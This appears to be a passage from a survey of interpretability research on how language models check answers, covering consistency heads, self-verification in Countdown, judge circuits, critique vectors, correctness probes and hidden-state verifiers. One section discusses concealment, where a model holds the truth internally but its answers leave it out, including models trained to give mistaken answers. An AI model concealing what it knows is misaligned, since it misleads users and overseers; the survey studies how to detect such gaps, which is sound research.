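In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave such a prompt to four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each model read a word problem and a short solution, then completed a sentence saying whether the reasoning was valid. Every problem required adding two single-digit numbers with a total between 10 and 19. Flawed solutions had a wrong number either in the equation or in the final answer. The problems came in eight wordings, with 6,000 pairs of flawed and sound solutions for each combination of wording and error type.

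For each wording, the resulting circuit had 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, and reproduced almost the whole margin. Most of the important connections were in the middle layers, at the token where the final answer appears. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuit for errors in the final answer shared 92% of its connections with the larger circuit for errors in the equation. The errors are in different places, but in both cases one total is 13 and the other is 16.

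The circuits contain attention heads that respond to this mismatch. Bertolazzi and colleagues call them consistency heads. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one such head links the digits of the final answer to the digits of the total in the equation. All the totals start with 1, so the first digits always match, and the attention between them is always high. The attention between the second digits is high when both numbers are 13 but low when they are 16 and 13. Other heads respond most strongly when the digits differ.

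If the verdict depends on these heads, the model should accept a solution that repeats the same wrong total. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore tested solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." They paired each flawed solution with a sound one and counted the pair as correct only if the model rejected the first and accepted the second, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Wrong total in the equation only | Same wrong total in both places |
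|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models gave the right total every time when they had to complete the equation themselves, so difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain their failures. Qwen-2.5-Math, which has extra training in mathematics, was the best of the four at catching a mismatch, at 99%, and the worst at catching a repeated error. Its mismatch score alone would have made it look as if it checks sums.

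Bertolazzi and colleagues also patched the heads. While Qwen-2.5-1.5B read a solution with a repeated error, they replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from a solution whose totals didn't match. The model then caught many more of the errors, and the other three models improved as well. This shows that the heads can control the verdict, but not that the model could have caught the error by itself, because the patch brought in a mismatch signal from another prompt. The researchers also multiplied the patched patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, so the heads probably had a stronger effect than they ever do in normal use.

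A consistency check can catch some errors. If the two totals differ, at least one is wrong, so on those prompts the verdict depends on whether the solution is correct. When a solution repeats the same error, the verdict is mostly independent of correctness. A single model can therefore detect one kind of error and miss another in the same ten-word solution.

### The sum arrives after the check

The models can add 5 and 8, but the result doesn't affect their verdict. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the model does things. They traced a separate circuit for computing the sum and found most of it in the higher layers. They also trained probes to read the correct total from each layer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers, while the six consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13. Within a single pass, information moves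 only from lower layers to higher ones, so a comparison in layer 12 can't use a total that becomes available much later.

The other models fit this explanation less neatly. As it predicts, probes could read the total in the middle layers of Phi-3-Mini, which also caught the most repeated errors. But probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math, which caught almost none of these errors. Having the total early enough may be necessary for catching them, but not sufficient.

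Bertolazzi and colleagues tested the explanation by making the computed total available in an early layer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they took the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated total and added it to the hidden state in layer 1 at the second digit. This probably works because a language model predicts one token ahead. After "5 + 8 = 1", its late layers predict a 3. The intervention adds this 3 to the position where the solution has a 6. When the consistency heads later compare that position with the 6 in "16 apples", the two no longer match cleanly. In a correct solution, the position already holds a 3, so the intervention changes little.

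Detection of repeated errors improved by "around 81%", which almost certainly means percentage points, a rise in accuracy from about 12% to about 93%. A relative gain of 81% would raise it only to about 22%, which wouldn't fit Bertolazzi and colleagues' description of the gap as effectively closed. Accuracy on solutions with an error only in the equation didn't fall much. The same kind of intervention helped Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini considerably but Llama-3.2-3B only modestly.

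After the repair, the same comparison checks the sum, because one of the two numbers now depends on the actual value of 5 plus 8. So these models already have the components needed to verify the sum, but the components are connected in the wrong order.

The models in this experiment had to give a verdict immediately. A model that can write before judging can put "5 + 8 = 13" into its own text, and the 13 then enters at the bottom layer like any other token. Writing out the sum thus has much the same effect as copying activity from layer 22 to layer 1, so the experiment is better evidence about instant verdicts than about models that reason at length first. It also covers only additions of two single digits, in small models released in 2024.

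### Comparing an attempt with a target

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that checks its own attempts while it writes. The task is Countdown, a number game in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 20, 14 and 40 and the target is 28, one solution is 40 × 14 / 20.

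Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on this game by reinforcement learning, with one reward for reaching the target and another for using the right format. The trained model writes out one combination after another and follows each with a verdict, either "this works" or "not" followed by the target number. Because this layout never varies, they could examine the model just before each verdict.

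The target is in the prompt, so the researchers expected the model to look it up. They searched for attention heads that give at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model has just produced a correct total, and found 33 among the model's 576. Nearly all of them are in the first 22 of 36 layers.

To test whether the heads matter, Lee and colleagues took 300 problems that the model had solved and recognised as solved, then disabled the heads whenever the model was about to give a verdict. With all 33 disabled, the model almost always rejected its own correct solutions and kept searching. Disabling just three, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect.

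The three heads are only part of the circuit. Lee and colleagues picked them by calculating how strongly each head's output would activate certain later units. Other ways of ranking the heads gave different sets, some with as many as 17 heads, and disabling those sets also stopped verification. One head in layer 17 belongs to all of these sets. The test also covers only correct attempts. It shows that the model needs the heads to write "this works", but "not" may simply be what it writes when it gets no signal of a match. Most attempts in Countdown fail, so "not" would be a sensible default.

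Activity in the later units indicates whether the model has found a solution, but it doesn't decide the model's verdict. In the second half of the network, Lee and colleagues found units that push the model towards words such as "success", "yes" and "correct", and others that push it towards words for failure, often in Chinese. Silencing the "success" units made "this" less probable, but it remained the model's top choice.

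This is partly because an idle "failure" unit has a slightly negative value instead of zero, which pushes the verdict slightly towards success. Silencing both kinds of unit disrupted the verdict more than silencing the "success" units alone, and disabling the three attention heads disrupted it even more. Most of the "success" units also became inactive when the heads were disabled, so they depend on the comparison and mainly pass its result along.

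Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created this mechanism. Lee and colleagues gave the original Qwen2.5-3B five worked examples of the game, and it could then play in the same format. Disabling the heads that attend to the target almost always disrupted this model's verdicts too, although the model sometimes recovered afterwards. The three heads from layer 17 mattered less in the original model, which suggests that training concentrated an existing mechanism in fewer places.

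A larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was harder to disrupt. Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to 5% of attention, found that 552 of the model's 1,920 heads attend to the target, and narrowed these down to 351. With those heads disabled, the model usually rejected a correct solution at first, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. So it probably has other ways of reaching the verdict. Disabling 351 heads is also much less precise than disabling three, and may disrupt more than the check.

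### When a match is a valid test

Both circuits compare numbers that are already in the text. The difference lies in where the second number comes from.

| | Sums about apples | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| The model compares | The total in the equation with the final answer | The total of an attempt with the target |
| Source of the second number | The solution under review | The problem |
| A match means | The solution agrees with itself | The attempt reaches the target, if its total is right |
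| Errors that get through | The same wrong total twice | A total the model has miscalculated |

In Countdown, the only aim is to reach the target, so comparing the total with the target is a valid test. In the apple problems, the text doesn't give the correct total. The model compares the calculated total with the final answer instead of redoing the sum, which catches a mistake only if it wasn't carried through to the final answer. Most people who wrongly calculate 16 will also answer "16 apples", so the comparison will miss their mistake.

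Even in Countdown, the comparison covers only the last step. In one transcript from Lee and colleagues, the numbers are 3, 87 and 38 and the target is 46. The model first tries 87 − 38 − 3, which equals 46, but it calculates the result as 113, compares that with 46, and rejects a correct solution. In its next attempt it correctly calculates 87 − 38 as 49, but it doesn't return to the solution it rejected. The model makes the comparison correctly both times, and the error is in the arithmetic before it.

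The bat-and-ball problem is closer to Countdown than to the apples because it states the total price, which a model can compare with the total that a proposed answer implies. Any problem where you can substitute the proposed answer back in has such a target. A model with good matching heads and reliable arithmetic could verify answers to these problems even if it couldn't verify a bare sum.

### Checking without a target

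When the text doesn't include a correct answer to check against, the model has to produce one. To verify "5 + 8 = 16", it must compute 13, compare it with 16, and base its verdict on the result. A model can have any one of these abilities without the others. The four models in *The Validation Gap* could compute the sum and compare two numbers, but they showed little sign of basing their verdicts on a comparison between the computed sum and the stated one.

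Patching can directly test whether a model checks a sum by redoing it. If a model rejects "5 + 8 = 16", researchers can replace its internal total for 5 + 8 with its internal total for 7 + 9, which is 16. If the model's verdict depends on redoing the sum, it should now accept the equation. If the verdict comes from comparing the numbers on the page, the patch should make no difference. Swapping in the total from 6 + 7 would be a useful control, since that total is also 13 and the model should still reject the equation.

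Some models compute the information needed for a real check. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined models doing longer additions and used probes to read two quantities from the final layer for each column: the sum of the digits in that column and the amount carried over from the columns to the right. Together, these determine the digit the model should write. If the column adds up to 7 and the carry is 1, the digit must be 8, and a model that writes 6 has contradicted its own calculation. But an outside program makes this comparison. The model can't use the contradiction to correct itself within the same pass, because no layers follow the final one.

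Lee and colleagues call a check "context-based" if it compares something against a number in the prompt and "prior-based" if it relies on general knowledge. They suspect the two kinds use similar parts of a model's activity, but they studied only context-based checks. In a prior-based check, such as judging whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, the model has to recall the capital before it can compare anything, and the recall may come too late for the comparison, as the sums did.

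Some circuits respond to things that aren't in the text. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal activity at one of ten positions while keeping the prompt the same, then asked the model whether and where a change had occurred. In three model families, they found middle-layer heads that influence whether the model reports a change, and heads in a later layer that help select the position. Comparing words in the prompt can't explain these reports. Detecting a change to a hidden state is very different from detecting a wrong sum, but the result removes one reason for thinking that such heads can only match text.

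### Judges that read a source

Most model judges assess prose, where the relevant facts are spread over a page. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) asked whether such a judge finds the particular defect or just gives a rating that fits the patterns in its training data. They patched two models that rate news summaries from 1 to 5, Themis (8 billion parameters) and Prometheus (7 billion). They had GPT-4o plant one small error in each summary, such as a swapped name, a changed number, a misspelling or a wrong tense, and record which tokens it changed.

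The two judges process these errors in a similar order. The lowest layers register the altered word. Attention below layer 15 then carries information about it to the end of the prompt, where later layers turn that information into a rating. The rating becomes readable quite suddenly, at layer 26 of 32 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. In Themis, layers 10 and 11 contain 30% of the heads that affect the rating, about five times their share of all heads. Some of these heads push towards the lower rating and some towards the higher one.

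The judges also give lower scores for errors of fact than for errors of style. Themis tends to give a 2 to a summary with a swapped name or a reversed meaning, and a 4 to one with a wrong tense. When a name or number is swapped, attention in the middle layers concentrates on the changed word, which Vasava and Jiang interpret as retrieval from the article. When a preposition is wrong, attention spreads to the neighbouring words, as expected if the judge is checking grammar. The order of processing was the same on a second set of articles from the BBC.

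Fine-tuning again adjusted an existing mechanism. Llama-3-8B, which was fine-tuned to make Themis, already sends the information along the same route, but it reaches a rating two layers later and its stages are less distinct. It changed its rating for only about 39% of the altered summaries.

This is good evidence that the judges respond to the specific error and not just to the general look of the summary. It is weaker evidence that they compare the summary with the article. A swapped name can be surprising on its own, such as when the summary calls a footballer the head of a central bank, and a model can detect that without using the article. A stricter experiment would change the article to agree with the altered summary. A judge that compares the two should then stop flagging an error.

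*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits in five models, with up to 27 billion parameters, for tasks such as judging grammar, comparing the meanings of two sentences and choosing the better of two responses. Each model judged the same material twice, once on a scale from 1 to 5 and once with a label such as "yes" or "no".

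The rating circuit and the label circuit shared a set of components in the middle and late layers, which Feldhus and colleagues call the Latent Evaluator. Other components, mostly near the output, were used for only one format. Disabling the Latent Evaluator destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, it damaged factual knowledge less than disabling an equal number of random components did, with one exception among the tests. In Gemma-3-12B, however, accuracy on clinical questions fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after disabling random components, so its judging and its knowledge seem to depend on some of the same components.

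Feldhus and colleagues then copied the shared activity from a prompt where the model gave the top rating into a prompt where it would normally answer "no". In Qwen2.5-7B, this turned at least 99% of the verdicts positive on three of the five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it worked on 97% of the sentence comparisons but on at most about 5% of the cases in each of the other tasks. They attribute the failures to the components that produce the output format, but concede that the shared activity itself might depend on the format.

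A common judging stage would explain how one model can apply the same standard to many kinds of text. But the stage could equally represent the result of a check or a prediction of what readers would approve. Several of the tasks, such as predicting the star rating of a restaurant review, have no right answer apart from what people think. To distinguish a verifier from a human simulator, the researchers would have to trace the same stage while the model judges text with flaws that people overlook.

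### A direction for doubt in reasoning models

The largest model in this group of studies has 32 billion parameters and reasons in writing before it answers. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted a false sum such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the reasoning of four models, the smallest with 4 billion parameters. Often the models carried the error through their written reasoning to a wrong conclusion but still gave the right final answer. The researchers suspected that the models had detected the error internally without mentioning it.

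To look for an internal trace of checking, researchers recorded models' hidden states while the models wrote correct final answers, some after flawed reasoning and some after sound reasoning. They subtracted the average hidden state for sound reasoning from the average for flawed reasoning to get what they called the critique vector. This vector translates into words like "wrongly", "Nope", "Wait" and "however".

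Adding the vector to a model's activity made the model better at finding mistakes in other people's solutions, with a gain of about 5% on one set of competition-level problems. On the problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B normally reached the right answer 77% of the time. Adding the vector raised this to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered it to just over 50%.

The vector Phan and colleagues added may help models catch errors partly by making them more inclined to object, since Qwen3-4B also rejected more correct solutions with it. That can't be the whole effect, because objecting more isn't enough to reach the right final answer. In one example, a 32-billion-parameter model at first accepted 7 + 2 + 20 = 30. With the vector added, it redid the sum in writing, got 29 and rejected the step. Here the vector seems to have triggered a check that the model then carried out in the text. Troitskii,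 Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found something similar on a smaller scale. A few internal features make the word "wait" more or less likely, and some of them lead the model to double-check its work.

It is less clear that the silent recoveries involve detecting an error. A model could ignore the flawed conclusion and solve the problem again while writing its answer, without judging the reasoning. Phan and colleagues tried to rule this out by hiding the question, and some recoveries still occurred. But flawed reasoning usually still contains the question's numbers, so a model may be able to start again from those.

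### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

A circuit can reproduce a model's correct answers without reproducing its errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, using a well-studied task for GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Four circuits found by earlier methods made the same choice as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong, where the circuits mostly chose the correct name.

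The missing behaviour came partly from attention heads that the circuits had left out. When Zhang and colleagues restored some of them, one circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors instead of 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Circuits for newer models also tended to reproduce errors less well. Some of these differences shrank or disappeared when Zhang and colleagues compared only equally close decisions, since small disturbances easily change a close decision.

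Studies of checking are prone to this problem because they mostly start from successful checks. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced circuits on pairs that the models had judged correctly, Lee and colleagues disabled heads on problems the model had solved, and Vasava and Jiang discarded summaries whose planted error barely changed the rating. A judge may overlook a swapped name because it never made the comparison, or because other components outweighed the result. Researchers can't distinguish these causes by tracing a circuit only on detected errors.

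The repeated totals in the apple problems are a partial exception. Bertolazzi and colleagues used the circuit to predict an error that the models would miss, and the models did miss it. Even so, Phi-3-Mini judged 41% of those pairs correctly, which it could not have done by only comparing the two totals.

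## How an internal verdict reaches the answer, or fails to

A model judge that fails to report an error may never have checked for it, or may have detected it without the detection affecting its answer. The output is the same either way, so researchers train probes to look for a correct verdict in the hidden states, then ask whether that verdict affects the output.

### Training and testing a probe

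Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. They asked four small models questions such as what the capital of Connecticut is, let them answer freely, and labelled each response by comparing it with the known answer. They then saved the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token and fitted a linear probe, which has the form

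p = σ(w · h + b).

Here p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct, w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. The test uses answers to questions that were not in the probe's training data.

Researchers usually score such probes by AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a perfect AUC even if it scores every answer above 0.5 and every answer would therefore pass a cutoff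 of 0.5.

How well a probe detects wrong answers from a model's internal activations depends on which token it is applied to. On trivia questions, Orgad and colleagues' probes of Mistral-7B-Instruct reached an AUC of 0.71 at the last token of the response, and 0.85 at the end of the answer itself (for example, "Hartford"). On mathematics, the same change of token raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.92. A probe that finds no signal may therefore have been applied to the wrong token.

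The probes also worked poorly outside the tasks they were trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others, where the probes rarely did much better than a simple score based on the model's output probabilities. Transfer worked best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of trivia questions, so a probe that detects errors about capital cities may be useless for detecting errors in arithmetic.

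### Control tasks and description length

A probe is a small learner, so it may learn to solve a task that the language model hasn't solved. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels. If the real task is to say whether a word is a noun or a verb, for instance, the control task assigns each distinct word an arbitrary category. They then compute

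selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scores 90% on the control, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 95% score is weak evidence about the hidden states. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe with low selectivity may have used some irrelevant feature instead of the property of interest.

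Control tasks with random labels don't always work as intended. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control assumes that hidden states contain nothing that helps with random labels, but they contain each word's identity, and a probe can learn which label goes with each word.

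A control can also target one particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any other link to success. All 50 main probes beat this control. A similar control for a correctness probe would shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among answers of equal length.

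Accuracy also doesn't show how hard a label was to extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this effort in bits. In the version that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes, the probe predicts the labels one after another and updates after each. The total is

L = −Σ log₂ p(yₜ | hₜ, θₜ₋₁),

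where yₜ is the next label, hₜ is its hidden state and θₜ₋₁ is the probe trained on all earlier examples. Suppose two probes end up equally accurate on 1,000 balanced verdicts. Each pays 1 bit per label while it is guessing and 0.3 bits once it has learned the pattern. If one learns the pattern after 50 examples, its total is 50 + 0.3 × 950 = 335 bits. If the other needs 800 examples, its total is 860 bits. The verdict is easier to extract in the first case, so the model's own later layers could probably use it more easily too.

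A language model may represent whether an answer is correct without using that information in its output. For example, a hidden state might consist of two numbers, one for whether the answer is correct and one for how fluent it sounds. If the margin that determines the model's output weights correctness by 0 and fluency by 1, a probe can read correctness perfectly even though correctness has no effect on the output. Activation patching can show whether a signal has an effect, but an easier first step is to compare the probe with the margin.

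### A model that always answers YES

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) made this comparison with logic problems. Each problem gave premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. There were 600 problems, built from 30 patterns of argument, each written out on 20 topics. Each problem appeared once with the true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit, such as a negation or a swap of two names.

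Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, answered YES on all 1,200 trials and so got half of them right. It also answered YES to 503 more false conclusions that a program had generated by fixed rules. Reversing the order of the two options made no difference. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, the model gave a few NO answers, but mostly to false conclusions, where the right answer was now YES, so its accuracy fell to 38%.

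Linear probes could nevertheless distinguish true conclusions from false ones. Villuri and colleagues fitted each probe on 29 patterns of argument and tested it on the remaining one, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a pattern. The AUC was 0.964, and the probes classified 89.8% of trials correctly. The signal was weak in the first few layers and grew stronger through the middle layers.

Most of this information reached the output. The model's margin, its score for YES minus its score for NO, had an AUC of 0.887, so it was usually higher for true conclusions than for false ones. But the margin was positive on every trial, so the model always answered YES, even when the conclusion was false. The mean margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

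Suppose the margin is 3.3 for a true conclusion and 2.6 for a false one. The model answers YES to both because both margins are above zero. With the threshold at 2.93, about the value Villuri and colleagues fitted, it answers YES to the true conclusion and NO to the false one. Moving the threshold alone raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, again on patterns left out of the fit. Setting the threshold at the median margin did equally well and required no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were true.

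Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect. Its accuracy rose to 81.4% and its average margin moved almost exactly to zero, while the AUC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have mainly corrected the model's bias towards YES, rather than taught it logic. Letting the model reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margin did as well, so the written reasoning probably added real checking.

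Before it was trained to follow instructions, Qwen3-0.6B already answered YES nearly every time, so having learned to please people doesn't explain its bias toward approval. The 4-billion-parameter version had no such bias at the same stage.

The validity of the conclusions changed how strongly the small model favoured YES, but never enough to change its stated verdict. Whether the model "verified" them therefore depends on which of the two we count as its judgement. Villuri and colleagues didn't alter the hidden states to test causes, so the signal that the probes found may not be what changed the model's preference for YES.

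### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might contain no information about correctness.

| Reason | AUC of a probe | AUC of the margin | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Concealment | High | Near 0.5 | Read the hidden states |
| Absence | Low | Low | None without further computation |

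Concealment, the concern raised in the vault report, occurs when a system contains the truth but its answers leave it out. Researchers built a similar gap into the quirky models by training them to give Bob's mistaken answers. In Qwen3-0.6B, the failure was mostly miscalibration, and the 0.076 difference between the probe and the margin roughly measures what was concealed. "Absence" here means only that a linear probe found nothing, and a more complex probe might find something.

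Larger models had better-placed thresholds and concealed less.

| Measurement | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

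The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one when answering freely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Its accuracy alone could therefore make it look worse at logic.

Reading the hidden states still helped a little at 4 billion parameters. The probe gave the right verdict on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 trials that the model got wrong. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, or 60 errors, so it must also have misjudged about 30 trials that the model got right.

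Prompt wording can also move the threshold. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the AUC of the margin changed much less. If a critic is much more accurate with one prompt than another, the better prompt may only have moved its threshold.

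Arbitrary labels caused a different failure. When "B" meant the conclusion followed and "A" meant it didn't, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The model therefore separated true from false conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them. Reversing its answers would fix this, but moving the threshold can't.

### Checking the premises or judging plausibility

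Some of the false conclusions might look wrong even to a reader who hasn't seen the premises. To measure this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt and trained new probes. They also replaced the premises with those of another problem.

| False conclusions | Probe AUC with the right premises | Probe AUC without premises |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.962 | 0.817 |
| Role swaps | 0.915 | 0.592 |

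When the premises were replaced with another problem's, the AUC over all types was 0.828, so much of the overall signal came from the conclusion alone. Negated conclusions were especially easy to spot, with an AUC of 0.933 without any premises. Of the 600 false conclusions in the main set, 527 reversed a statement from positive to negative or vice versa, so the headline figure of 0.964 mostly measures performance on a kind of error that surface imitation can catch.

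Role swaps are better evidence of verification. They change who does what to whom, as when "the editor pays the printer" becomes "the printer pays the editor", but use exactly the same words as the true conclusion. Without the premises, the probe did only slightly better than guessing, so its AUC of 0.915 with the premises must come mostly from information about them. However, there were only 46 role swaps, and the control tests only what a probe can read. The model's own margin may depend more on plausibility than the probe does.

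Villuri and colleagues then designed a task in which it is impossible to tell from a claim alone whether it is true. An ant moves around a grid by steps such as three units left and two units up, and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. Each false position is the true endpoint of some other path, so true and false claims look alike. A probe given only the claim had an AUC of exactly 0.500, which is chance level.

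Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The model seems to have computed something about the short paths, but the margin's gain over chance was less than half the probe's. A partial check could produce this result. For example, if all the horizontal moves go left, any endpoint to the right of the start is wrong, and a model can detect that without adding up the moves.

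A 1.7-billion-parameter model got 52.5% right on this task, with a margin AUC of 0.799. A fitted threshold raised its accuracy to 70.9%. Because the claims alone give no clue to the right answer, these results are stronger evidence of checking than the higher scores on the logic problems.

### Claims of hidden knowledge

Most studies of hidden knowledge use answers that a model wrote itself, so the signal they find could come from the visible text. Villuri and colleagues tested this by asking models to write the conclusions of the logic problems. They compared probes of the hidden states with a classifier that used ten features of the written answer, such as length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading and the probes reached 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a wrong answer was easy to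 recognise from the text alone.

The grading method also mattered. When Villuri and colleagues graded answers by counting keywords, the probes appeared to predict correctness well, but the grades depended on the wording. When two language models later judged the answers, the share graded correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. A probe trained on keyword grades can therefore do well by predicting which words an answer contains.

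These results weaken Orgad and colleagues' case for hidden knowledge, because that work compared probes with output probabilities but not with features of the text. When they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct whether its own answer was true and scored answers by the probability of "True", the AUC was at most 0.74 on trivia and 0.60 on mathematics, compared with 0.85 and 0.92 for the probes. A misplaced threshold can't explain this gap, because AUC measures how well the scores rank the answers and doesn't depend on a threshold.

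Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question. This helped most where the model had no clear preference for the correct answer, with gains of 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error. Because the question was the same for all 30 answers, the probe couldn't have succeeded just by recognising hard questions.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined hidden knowledge in terms of such rankings. For each question they formed every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and computed

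K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

A model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its hidden states gives a higher K than any score that uses only its output probabilities. The experiment tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called B58, so BMW is a tempting answer. The candidates were two correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, and its probability of calling each answer true ranked five correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

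On average across the models, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best output score, a difference that would raise a K of 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer once the researchers added it to the list.

The practical gain was smaller. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them, so the model couldn't use much of its hidden knowledge unless it also generated the correct answer.

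Villuri and colleagues found a much smaller gap than Gekhman and colleagues. Model size doesn't explain the difference, but the task may. A model can judge a logical conclusion from the premises it is given, whereas a factual answer depends on what the model has stored. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on labelled answers to similar questions, while the model's judgement of "True" was not. The probe could have learned, for instance, what kinds of company are usually the manufacturer. Gekhman and colleagues' result shows that the hidden states support a better ranking than the model expresses, but part of the improvement may come from the probe's training.

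### Verifiers that read hidden states

If hidden states contain a verdict, developers can use it to choose among a model's answers even when the model can't state it. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this without training a classifier. For each solution, it subtracts the hidden states at the start of the model's reasoning from those at the end. It averages these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions, then approves a new solution whose difference is closer to the correct average than to the incorrect one.

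CLUE correctly judged 80.9% of the solutions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote for a 2024 mathematics competition. GPT-4o correctly judged 58.6% when it read the final response, and 47.5% when it also read the reasoning. CLUE correctly judged 81.1% of a stronger 4-billion-parameter model's solutions, but approving all of them would have done almost as well, because about 79% were correct. CLUE caught only about half of the incorrect ones.

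CLUE may also rely on a simpler signal than correctness, such as length. Hidden states at the end of a long, wandering argument probably differ from those at the end of a short one, and Liang and colleagues didn't compare CLUE with a rule based only on length.

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a network with about 2 million parameters to rank a model's solutions from the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step. In 15 of 16 comparisons, it matched or beat a text-reading verifier with 55 million parameters. They measured AUC among solutions to the same problem, so a network couldn't raise its score by recognising hard problems. On school mathematics, the network using hidden states had an AUC of 0.724, while a similarly small network that read only the text had 0.519.

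The text may still contain the necessary information. In that comparison, the small text reader had to learn to read from scratch, while the hidden states came from a model that had already processed every sentence. A text-reading verifier with 7 billion parameters did better than HSRM on the harder benchmarks. HSRM most clearly shows that a model's own processing makes a verdict easy to extract, which is close to what description-length probing measures.

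The verdict was also clearer once the model had finished reasoning. For a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, HSRM's AUC was 0.672 when it read the whole text and 0.884 when it read only the final answer. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states during the reasoning may reflect a mistake that the model later corrects.

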